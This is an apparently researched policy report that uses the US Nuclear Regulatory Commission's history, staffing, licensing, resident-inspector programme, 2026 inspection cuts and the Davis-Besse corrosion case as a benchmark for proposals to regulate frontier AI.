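# The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Staff, Fees and Resident Inspectors as a Benchmark for an AI Regulator

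## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and why AI policy cites it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants. It also oversees the radioactive materials that hospitals, universities and factories use. A company needs the NRC's permission before it can run a power reactor in the United States, and the agency then inspects the plant and charges the company fees for as long as the plant operates. The NRC does not regulate nuclear weapons, which are the responsibility of the Departments of Energy and Defense.

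Since at least 2023, people who want the government to oversee the most capable AI systems have cited the NRC as a precedent, mostly in passing and alongside the regulators of drugs and aircraft. In September and October 2026, a member of Congress, a Harvard law professor and a safety specialist who had just left OpenAI revived the nuclear comparison more forcefully, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

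### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the NRC

Congress created the NRC to end a conflict of interest at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had put nuclear technology under the AEC, a civilian body whose main work at the time was making material for weapons. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC's five commissioners responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. By the early 1970s critics were arguing that the AEC's rules on radiation, plant siting and emergency cooling were too weak because the agency also promoted the industry.

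The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened on 19 January 1975. The AEC's promotional and weapons work went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

That separation is less clear today than it was in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* includes the mission statement that the commission adopted in January 2025 in response to the 2024 ADVANCE Act. Under it, the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The document also lists deregulation and a lighter regulatory burden among the agency's priorities. The NRC still doesn't promote nuclear power as the AEC did, since it neither funds nor builds reactors, but this wording is somewhat closer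 to the combined role that Congress split up. Anyone who proposes to copy the NRC should specify whether they mean the original agency or the current one.

A commission of up to five members heads the NRC. The President nominates them, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and the President picks one as chairman. The commissioners make policy and regulations, issue orders to licensees (the companies that hold NRC licences) and decide legal disputes brought before them. An executive director runs the staff, who work at headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, at four regional offices near Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago and Dallas, and at nuclear plants.

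### How many people, and what they do

The United States has 94 operating power reactors, which supply nearly a fifth of its electricity. Maria Korsnick, head of the industry's trade association, gave that count to a House subcommittee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Latta-Backed Bills Would Speed Nuclear Reactor Construction*. The reactors stand on a little over fifty sites because many plants have two or three units.

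Papers on AI policy tend to put the NRC's staff at about 3,000, which is out of date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power* in September 2026 that the NRC lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the NRC used 2,784 full-time equivalents (FTE), each equal to one person working full time for a year. Subtracting 500 leaves roughly 2,300 people in the middle of 2026. This is an estimate, since FTE measure working time rather than the number of people, but it should be close.

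The budget sorts these people by what they regulate:

| Full-time equivalents | Fiscal 2024, used | Fiscal 2025, enacted | Fiscal 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | 1,447 | 1,498 | 1,372 |
| New reactors | 270 | 294 | 315 |
| Nuclear materials and waste | 465 | 477 | 461 |
| Corporate support | 551 | 588 | 576 |
| Inspector General | 52 | 63 | 68 |
| Total | 2,784 | 2,921 | 2,792 |

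Some totals are off by one because of rounding. The last column shows the agency's 2025 request, which may differ from the number of people at work in 2026. About half of the agency's working time goes to operating reactors and only a ninth to new ones, although new reactors get most of the political attention. A fifth goes to corporate support, such as computer systems, guards and personnel security. The 1,372 FTE for operating reactors come to nearly 15 for each of the 94 reactors, excluding support staff.

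Those budget lines cover licensing, inspection and research, but the agency's offices show more clearly how the work is divided. The NRC reorganized them in the summer of 2026. Under the plan described in Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026), the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation concentrates on licensing for existing reactors, and a new Office of Advanced Reactors licenses and oversees new ones. A new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector inspects operating reactors. The four regional offices now report to it, and Mike King, the executive director, expected it to be the largest office on the operating-reactor side. A single office handles licensing and inspection for radioactive materials. The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research provides technical expertise independent of the companies, and under the new plan it also trains the technical staff.

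### From application to inspection

A licence is legal permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, with conditions attached. A power reactor's conditions run to hundreds of pages and cover matters such as how many cooling pumps must be working before the plant may run. The first licence lasts up to 40 years, and renewals add 20 at a time. The two reactors at St. Lucie in Florida received their second renewal in the spring of 2026, Nuclear News reported. The NRC can amend, suspend or revoke a licence, which gives it most of its power over a company.

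To get a licence, a company files a safety analysis report with the NRC. The report describes the site and the design, analyses the accidents that could happen, and gives calculations meant to show that the fuel would stay cool and the radiation would stay inside. NRC staff read it, send back questions, sometimes run their own calculations, and then write an evaluation. British regulators call the equivalent document a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI researchers have mostly adopted the British term. British operators argue towards broad goals and have considerable freedom in how they do it, while American applicants show that the plant meets each of a large number of detailed rules. This difference matters for AI because the American approach is only possible once someone has written the rules.

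The burden of proof lies with the applicant. An opponent who wants a hearing has to raise a specific objection and give some support for it, but the applicant must then show that the objection fails. The NRC may grant an operating licence only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public. If the evidence doesn't support that finding, the NRC cannot grant the licence, even if nobody has proved that the reactor is dangerous.

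Once a plant is running, though, if the licensee contests a new order, the NRC staff bear the burden of proof because they are proposing the change. An AI regulator whose powers began only after a model's release would always start from that weaker position. Required approval before operation is probably the most valuable thing it could take from nuclear law, and it is also the part that would affect AI companies most.

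In an inspection, NRC employees check whether a plant complies with its licence and the rules. They read records, watch tests and walk through the buildings. They see only a sample, and the licensee remains responsible for everything, including what no inspector looks at. Every operating plant gets a minimum programme, called the baseline inspection, and plants that perform badly are inspected more.

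The NRC needs an appropriation for all of this, which is Congress's legal permission for an agency to spend a stated sum in a year. It asked for about $971 million for fiscal 2026, most of which licensees and applicants pay back to the Treasury in fees. Without the appropriation, the agency could not spend the money, however much the industry had paid.

### Who wants a nuclear regulator for AI

Senators and witnesses were already making the comparison in May 2023, when they cited the Food and Drug Administration and nuclear oversight at a Senate hearing where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported this later that year and was skeptical. It questioned why officials in Washington would find the way forward first if the best technologists could not see it.

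Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, made the most direct request of 2026 after a safety researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. In a short note of 10 September, Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". His proposal would also require developers to have a model's containment certified before release, including kill switches and human permission for rewriting, and would make releasing an uncertified model a crime. Developers would be liable for AI agents on the open network and would have to insure against that liability. Congress would hold oversight hearings with researchers, and engineers who raised concerns would have legal protection.

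Nearly everything on Khanna's list has a counterpart in nuclear law. Certification before release amounts to a licence. Reactor owners have had to carry liability insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, wilful violations of the Atomic Energy Act can be crimes, and a section of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who report safety problems. The list is therefore closer to the real NRC than most uses of the analogy, but it covers only powers. It doesn't specify staff numbers, a budget or who would judge whether a kill switch works. At the NRC, reviewers make that kind of judgement. By the end of the month Khanna was also planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Citing CNBC, Stan (2026) described the bill in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* as a ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

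A day after Khanna's note, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein proposed an AI commission structured like the NRC. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) calls for several members, ideally five, with a chair, on the grounds that a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. Sunstein would also prefer the commission to be independent of the President, but he thinks it unlikely that Congress could still create one, because the Supreme Court has lately rejected the idea of independent agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. His fallback is for the President to promise publicly not to remove members without cause, though no court would enforce that promise.

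The NRC has faced the same problem. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* reports that all five sitting commissioners later agreed at a House hearing that the agency's independence is critical to the future of American nuclear energy, but their agreement does not restore the legal protection. If Congress modeled an AI regulator on the NRC in 2026, it would be copying an agency whose commissioners have reason to wonder how secure their seats are.

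David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his statement that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that errors were doing more harm as the models became more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI firms to learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot end in disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

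Some coverage presented Robinson's remarks as a call for an AI equivalent of the NRC. Chen's (2026) headline was *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, but the phrase Chen quotes from Robinson, about redundancy and "careful, time-consuming planning", is about how a company should prepare a release. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thinks new laws and regulations will not be enough and also wants a new science of keeping autonomous AI systems under control.

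Robinson is describing the operator and Khanna the regulator. The nuclear industry needs both, and they have partly separate histories. Many of the habits that Robinson admires owe a good deal to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the plant owners founded in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect and grade one another. The NRC can require a backup pump and check that it starts, but it cannot run the plant. Robinson also partly answers the objection in Reason when he says of this kind of care that AI companies "don't know how – but other people do". That is persuasive about organisation, but less so about the technical question of whether a given model is safe. If he is right that a new science is necessary, nobody yet has the equivalent of a reactor calculation for answering that question.

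These proposals leave two questions open. The first is which parts of the NRC an AI regulator could copy. Charging fees and issuing licenses mainly require a statute, but the NRC's technical reviews rely on decades of measurement, and all 94 American power reactors are of two basic types, both cooled by ordinary water. The second is how far the public bodies that test AI today fall short of the NRC, which has about 2,300 people, and whether more money would close the gap or there are not yet enough qualified people to hire.

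## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants, 1974 to 2026

A resident inspector is an NRC employee whose permanent workplace is a nuclear plant. Every operating plant in the United States has at least two. The 2026 plans to place examiners inside AI companies resemble this arrangement more than any other at the NRC. The agency needed several years and a serious accident to build it up.

Before 1978, NRC inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. In *NRC Inspection Alternatives*, Volgenau (1977), the director of the agency's inspection office, told the commissioners that inspectors spent only about 25 percent of their time on site. Preparation, travel and report-writing took up most of the rest. A signed maintenance record is weak evidence of how well a repair was done, but GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident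 Inspectors* (1983) found that visiting inspectors had spent much of their site time reading the company's records when they could have been watching work or taking their own measurements.

Some of this reliance on records was deliberate, because the NRC leaves responsibility for safety with the licensee. In Volgenau's words, "safety cannot be inspected into a plant". It has to come from sound design, capable staff and good management, and inspectors check that the company's own controls are working. Stationing inspectors at plants kept this division of responsibility but gave the NRC a better chance of noticing when documented controls were not being followed.

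### Choosing full-time inspectors

The Atomic Energy Commission began a trial in June 1974 with two inspectors, each living near two reactor sites. By the time the trial ended in late 1976, the inspectors were spending more time at the plants and knew them better, and the agency had a clearer picture of problems there. The agency found no clear evidence that the inspectors had lost their objectivity, but two people were far too few to settle the question. Loss of objectivity has remained the main worry about the post.

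Volgenau's office then compared five ways of organising inspection, with forecasts for fiscal 1981:

| Option | Inspection office staff | Cost, $ million | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors only, as before | 925 | 43.1 | 175,000 |
| Inspectors living near clusters of sites | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220,000 |
| Inspectors full time at each site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375,000 |
| Full time, and day and night at operating reactors | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825,000 |
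| Day and night, with an inspector always in the control room | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320,000 |

Volgenau recommended the third option. The cluster plan, which most resembled the trial, would have cost 7 percent less but produced only 60 percent as many hours on site. The extra hours would also have gone to plants that were close together, regardless of their safety record.

Volgenau found the choice between the third and fourth options the hardest, and price did not really decide it. On the figures in the table, moving from regional to full-time inspectors cost about $60 for each additional hour on site, while adding the night shifts would have cost only about $26. But Volgenau thought the night hours were worth little, because a full-time inspector could already be present for all the key events, not much of significance happened outside the main shift, and it would be difficult to give highly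 qualified people a challenging job at three in the morning. Anyone designing a similar post for another industry would also do well to ask what the examiner would do all day.

In Volgenau's comparison, the recommended option carried the greatest risk that inspectors would lose their objectivity, because most sites would have a single inspector who met the same plant employees every day.

### Three Mile Island and the rush to fill the posts

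President Carter asked the NRC in April 1977 to place resident inspectors at nuclear sites, and the commissioners approved the programme that June. In the summer of 1978 the agency moved its first 20 inspectors from regional offices to plants. The programme therefore began before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which people often credit with creating it.

That accident happened on 28 March 1979, when equipment failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The investigations that followed criticised the NRC as well as the plant. One lesson was that the agency had become preoccupied with licensing new plants and had paid too little attention to the ones already running. An NRC commissioner quoted this lesson to the agency in 2026.

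In July 1979 the inspection office proposed an inspector for each reactor unit, in addition to the one responsible for the whole site. Later that month the commissioners approved an expanded programme with at least two residents at most sites. The additional inspectors were to concentrate on watching the licensee's work directly. GAO reviewed the programme that November in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), when the NRC planned to have 174 residents by the end of fiscal 1981. GAO expected residents and regional inspectors together to be more effective than the old system.

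The NRC placed resident inspectors more slowly than it had planned. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) gives a goal of 49 residents by the end of September 1979, when the NRC had 40 in place. Administrative problems had slowed the start, and the response to Three Mile Island then diverted staff. By the end of November, 57 residents were on site and another 60 had been selected for transfer, against a goal of 157 by the end of fiscal 1980. GAO reported that the NRC had residents at 82 sites by December 1982, including plants under construction. The programme's annual funding had risen from $2.7 million to $11.4 million in four years.

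The NRC filled the posts mainly by moving experienced regional inspectors, and some refused to go. The agency lost 17 percent of its reactor operations inspectors in about a year, compared with 3.5 percent the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been told to move to a plant or expected to be. The NRC could not replace them quickly because a new inspector needed 18 to 24 months of training. The expansion had also depleted the regional offices that resident inspectors relied on for support.

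Residents achieved the immediate aim. Greher and colleagues found that they spent 54 percent of their time on inspection, about twice the share for regional inspectors. Plant managers liked having them there, partly because a resident could explain the rules and discuss technical problems with NRC headquarters on the plant's behalf. The same managers would not say that residents made the plants safer, but they had reasons to avoid suggesting that their plants needed help, so this doesn't prove that residents failed to improve safety. The early evidence on residents' presence and knowledge was much better than the evidence on safety.

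### The staffing rule of 1988 and its repeal

In 1988 the NRC, worried about safety performance, required every plant to have one more resident inspector than it had reactors. Staff called this the N+1 rule, where N is the number of reactors. The extra inspector was there to deal with problems specific to the plant and to cover holidays, training and absences. The basic inspection programme did not depend on that person.

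The NRC started exempting well-run plants from the N+1 staffing rule in the early 1990s, and its managers withdrew exemptions seven times when they became concerned again. By 1999 the staff wanted to end the rule. Travers (1999), in *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy*, argued that the conditions that had led to it no longer existed. The average number of automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) per reactor had fallen from 2.26 in 1988 to 0.49 in 1998, and significant events per reactor had fallen from 0.88 to 0.04.

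Travers, then the NRC's executive director, also had a practical reason for the change. Budget cuts were reducing the number of inspectors, and because the rule protected posts at the plants, most of the losses had been in the regional offices. Managers were borrowing residents from good plants to inspect bad ones. Without the rule, they could base more inspectors in the regional offices and send them where they were needed most. The change would affect 34 sites with more than one reactor.

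Travers proposed to keep a minimum of two residents at every operating site, including the 33 with a single reactor. Two people can cover for each other and discuss what they find. The NRC also meant the minimum to address a concern that Congress had raised in the programme's first year, that a lone inspector might grow too close to the plant. Greher and colleagues had called having a colleague on site the best way to reduce that risk.

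The commissioners accepted the proposal in January 2000. *Commission Voting Record* (Vietti-Cook, 2000) lists three votes in favour, one against and one divided. Chairman Richard Meserve approved on the understanding that no site would fall below two residents, that the agency would not move anyone unwillingly, and that the change would not itself reduce total inspection.

Edward McGaffigan, who voted against, was more worried about quality. In the last staff report, inspectors had a median of 0.6 years' experience as fully qualified residents. Plant managers had told McGaffigan they felt they were training their inspectors, and some had formally disputed the bills for the inspectors' time. He also pointed out that some sites had sometimes had fewer residents than reactors, even under the more generous rule.

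Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, objected in *NRC's Reduction in Nuclear Reactor Inspection Staff Poses Dangers* (2000). It calculated that plants would lose about three dozen inspectors, roughly 20 percent of those on site. It also cited an internal survey about the new oversight programme due to start that year, in which almost 45 percent of the NRC's regional staff doubted that the programme would catch failing performance before safety margins shrank significantly.

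The NRC replied, in effect, that inspectors would be moved rather than cut. Repealing the rule did not itself eliminate any jobs, but Travers's budget table showed the reactor programme's regional staff falling from 425 full-time equivalents in 1998 to 386 in 2001. Public Citizen was right that inspection was shrinking, even if it blamed the wrong decision. Having inspectors on site was also not enough to guarantee safety, as the NRC learned in 2002 from the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

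### What a resident does

The NRC described the job in December 2022. On a given day a resident might visit the control room, read the operators' log and watch them change the plant's settings. The resident walks through parts of the plant, observes tests and repairs on important equipment, and asks workers whether they have safety concerns. Residents do some of this work at night or on weekends. They also read entries in the corrective action program, where the company records problems and what it is doing about them. When something serious happens, the resident makes the NRC's first assessment of it.

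Resident inspectors need ready access to the plant to do this work. NRC rules require licensees to give them a rent-free office and the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Residents move around the plant without an escort and fetch documents themselves, so the company has little opportunity to arrange what they see.

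If a resident notices something wrong, the next steps are:

1. The resident tells the plant's operators, who have to correct any breach of the rules, and informs NRC managers if the matter is significant.
2. Inspectors decide whether the licensee fell short of a standard it should have met, and whether the problem is "more than minor". A minor problem goes into the company's corrective action program and usually stays out of the NRC's public report.
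3. A problem that passes this test becomes a finding. Inspectors answer a set of standard questions about it, which either place it in the lowest category or send it to specialists for a detailed risk calculation.
4. The finding receives a colour. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow substantial and Red high.
5. Findings above Green, along with poor results on the plant's performance indicators, bring additional inspections.

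For equipment that protects the reactor, the line between Green and White is an increase of one in a million per year in the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core. Yellow begins at ten times that increase and Red at a hundred times. Nearly all findings are Green. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, counted 972 findings over ten years under the procedure that checks how plants deal with their own problems, and only 12 were White.

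A resident cannot order the operators to shut the reactor down or replace a pump. Formal orders come from the commission or from senior officials acting for it, and the licensee can contest them. The resident's influence comes from knowing the plant, having managers who will listen, and working for an agency that can suspend the licence. An examiner with the same access but without such an agency would be well informed but have much less influence.

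### Training, time limits and the town

Most residents have degrees in engineering or science. Some served in the Navy's nuclear programme, some come from the industry and some join straight from college. Trainees now complete two introductory phases and a readiness assessment before going to a plant as apprentices. Apprentices may do basic inspection tasks independently while they continue to learn. A board of at least three members later tests whether candidates can apply their knowledge to situations they are likely to meet. Qualified residents take a refresher course every three years on the type of reactor they inspect.

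Qualified inspectors still have to learn each new plant, because American plants differ in design and in how their owners run them. Residents generally told GAO's auditors in 1983 that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a new site. Some said that after a couple of years they saw a pattern in faults that had first looked isolated, which led them to a deeper problem. Visiting inspectors are less likely to discover such problems this way.

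The longer an inspector stays at one plant, the greater the risk of regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees. The NRC originally limited residents to three years at one plant and raised the limit to five in 1981. It is now seven. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how an outgoing resident hands over to a successor, so that less knowledge of the plant is lost.

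In 1983, GAO argued against any fixed limit on how long a resident could stay at one plant. Moving cost each resident an estimated $7,700 more than the government would reimburse, and the NRC had not yet enforced its limit because it feared that people would resign. GAO preferred a flexible policy under which supervisors would visit monthly and residents would change supervisor every three years and occasionally spend two weeks at another plant. It noted that Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years, had never required them to move, and had not identified a case of lost objectivity. This evidence is not very strong, because GAO itself described the NRC's tests of objectivity as limited and an inspector who has lost objectivity is unlikely to report it.

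The NRC expected supervisors to look for patterns of behaviour. Under the guidance that GAO reprinted, they were to consider whether an inspector checked the company's information independently, followed up on equipment failures, and used moderate language about the licensee. Excessive hostility counted against an inspector, as did excessive sympathy. In one case GAO described, the NRC suspended an inspector for 30 days without pay for accepting free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee. That inspector worked from a regional office, so working away from the plant evidently did not fully protect an inspector's independence either.

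Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, and their neighbours may work there. The NRC discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and they have to disclose any existing relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. This must be hard in a small town where the plant is the largest employer. The agency also tracks whether residents gain experience beyond their own site. In 2025 that measure was red, the worst rating. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes this to the government shutdown late in the year.

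The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They made up only about one in twenty of the agency's employees.

### The inspection cut of March 2026

Residents carry out part of the baseline inspection, and regional inspectors do much of the rest. The baseline is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, the system the NRC introduced in April 2000 to inspect and rate plants. The baseline initially called for about 2,165 hours of inspection per site each year. By early 2026 the figure was 2,012 hours for a typical site with two reactors.

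On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a much larger reduction. The staff's proposal, which King signed as executive director, would bring the hours down by 38 percent, counting smaller changes made in 2025 and separate cuts to security inspections:

| Annual baseline hours per site | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
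| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Plant's handling of problems, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records two changes the commissioners made to this plan. The staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection that examines how a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with a smaller team and only once every three years. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy) puts the result at two inspectors and 35 hours a year. The staff had also proposed a new 175-hour engineering inspection every year, which the commissioners changed to every three years. Together these changes lower the total by about another 80 hours, so if the other estimates hold, the cut is closer to 42 percent than to the 38 percent the NRC announced.

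Every plant keeps at least two residents, but they spend 232 fewer hours a year per site on their own inspection procedures. They are to use 40 to 80 of those hours to help with engineering inspections and about 60 on subjects such as security and emergency planning, which regional specialists used to cover. The rest is held in reserve for unexpected problems. King expected the number of regional inspectors to fall and said this reserve would then be essential.

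The staff also raised the threshold for "more than minor". In most areas a problem must now have had some actual effect to meet it. A fault that reduces a safety margin but leaves the equipment able to work will generally count as minor. The licensee must still correct it, but the public will see fewer findings. The NRC had a reasonable complaint about the old test, because its regional offices had applied it differently for years. But the official signing for the office near Chicago declined to concur with the paper, and King acknowledged a formal staff objection to the new test.

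#### The NRC's reasons

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to look for improvements in its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. King argued that the record justified these changes. The annual number of events that could have been precursors to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. Since 2020, scrams had occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average annual number of findings above Green had been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before, though changes in the security thresholds explained some of that decline.

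The staff also looked at which inspections produced findings. Nilsen reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told employees that the programmes for security, radiation protection and emergency planning were mature and "don't yield a lot of findings". *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that changes to the plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident had made them less risky, while inspection hours had stayed nearly constant.

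#### The critics' case

That last claim is not quite right. Crowell pointed out in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the hours rose to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling again. Power Magazine reported in 2019 that security orders issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused most of the early increase. So the plants improved over a period with considerably more inspection than the NRC's comparison of two dates suggests. This doesn't prove that inspection caused the improvement, but it makes it harder to conclude that the plants would have done as well without it. King conceded that nobody could calculate the exact number of hours needed.

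Counting serious findings is also a poor way to judge an inspection meant to catch problems early. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) explains that engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of what they find is of low significance. The value appears only when an accident begins and the equipment has to work. Marzano and Crowell approved the overall plan but wanted engineering inspections to remain annual, and they did not prevail on that point. The staff listed among the disadvantages that inspectors might miss hidden faults and notice declining performance later.

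Marzano also worried about overloading residents. The NRC had told Congress in 1980 that no inspector could master every technical subject and that regional specialists would supply the missing expertise. Under the new programme, residents take on some of the specialists' work while the number of specialists is expected to fall. The commissioners ordered more training in response, which should help, but Crowell doubted that short courses could replace years of experience.

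Critics outside the commission focused more on its independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chairman, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, told Nilsen that the administration had undermined it. When the commissioners decided in April to stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' guards, Lyman's organisation objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that plant owners will run those drills after 2028 while the NRC observes. Stephen Burns, another former chairman, was less alarmed. He told Nilsen that a reduction was not wrong in itself but needed careful checking afterwards. An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen anonymously did not expect another major accident but thought inspectors would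 miss things.

The commissioners' decision tells the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's resources shift "from oversight to licensing". Crowell's most pointed objection was that this is uncomfortably close to the mistake investigators identified after Three Mile Island. The cut is still a defensible response to 25 years of better performance, but the NRC is also raising the reporting threshold and moving inspectors to other work, so it will have fewer ways to find out if it was wrong.

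The new programme took effect on 1 July 2026, and the staff plan to finish assessing it in December 2028. In September 2026 two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC what results would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed. Their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, gave the agency 15 days to answer.

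### What the post depends on

Much of resident inspectors' usefulness comes from the licensee's legal duty to give them access. A plant manager who dislikes an inspector's questions cannot end that access. An examiner who enters a company by invitation has to consider whether the company will invite them back after a harsh report.

Residents also need a steady supply of trained successors. A new trainee may need three or four years to qualify and then learn a particular plant. The NRC had trouble maintaining this supply when it expanded in 1979, and it still does. Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their intended staffing in 2025, Aird reported, though that was an improvement on earlier years. An AI regulator would start without a pool of experienced regional inspectors to move into resident posts.

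*NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum 2014) describes a survey by the NRC's inspector general in which only 52 percent of resident inspectors said they received timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. Nearly a fifth thought the agency did not properly consider people's backgrounds when assigning them to plants. Lochbaum, who had taught at the NRC's training centre, recalled a graduate who did well in the course on one type of reactor and was then sent to a plant with the other type. If residents can feel poorly supported in an agency with thousands of employees, a few examiners at a small AI regulator would probably feel even less supported.

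The United States has a little over fifty plant sites, so keeping two residents at each requires somewhat more than 100 people. Even fewer companies train frontier AI models, which would make staffing easier. But a nuclear plant changes slowly, so a resident who spends two years learning it can use that knowledge for another five, while an AI company may replace its leading model several times during an examiner's term.

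## The Davis-Besse corrosion of 2002, missed with inspectors on site

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in northern Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin lining still held in the cooling water. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), this was the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC's resident inspectors were at the plant while the hole was growing and knew about most of the warning signs.

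### How the hole formed

A reactor vessel contains the fuel and the pressurised water that cools it. Operators dissolve boric acid in the water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, the vessel's lid, or head, was made of more than six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it for the control rods. The nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack under stress in hot water.

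Water that leaks through such a crack usually turns to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do little harm. If some of it stays liquid, the acid becomes more concentrated and can eat away carbon steel at up to four inches a year. The NRC and the industry concluded in 1993 that plant staff would notice a leaking nozzle before the head lost much metal. But FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. NRC rules allowed 40 times as much from unidentified sources, and the plant's instruments could not measure so small a leak directly.

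There were other signs inside the containment building, which surrounds the reactor:

| Sign | Earlier | From 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from unidentified sources, gallons per minute | 0.06 or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a valve repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Changing the filters in the radiation monitors | Monthly | At times daily |
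| Boric acid on the vessel head | A light dusting in 1996, heavier at some nozzles | Large red-brown deposits by 2000 |

At first, the faulty valve caused most of the extra leakage and hid the smaller leak. After the repair, leakage stayed well above its old level. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown material, which a laboratory identified as rust, probably from a very small steam leak. Some carbon steel part was therefore corroding, but nobody knew which one.

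FirstEnergy had a good opportunity to find the corrosion when it refuelled the reactor in April 2000. Engineers inspected the reactor vessel head by pushing a camera through small openings around its edge, but boric acid deposits blocked the camera in places. They estimated that 15 gallons of boric acid had come out through the openings. Workers washed the head with hot water, but someone removed the cleaning equipment after a day without consulting the engineer in charge. The head went back onto the vessel on schedule with deposits still near its centre. The company then described the cleaning as successful in a newsletter.

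### The decision to run until February

In spring 2001 the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. This kind of crack can break a nozzle off and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting longer. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it next refuelled, at the end of March 2002.

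The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. About a week later FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and to have a particular operator ready to start emergency cooling. The NRC accepted, and learned only afterwards that this operator would also have other duties. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing".

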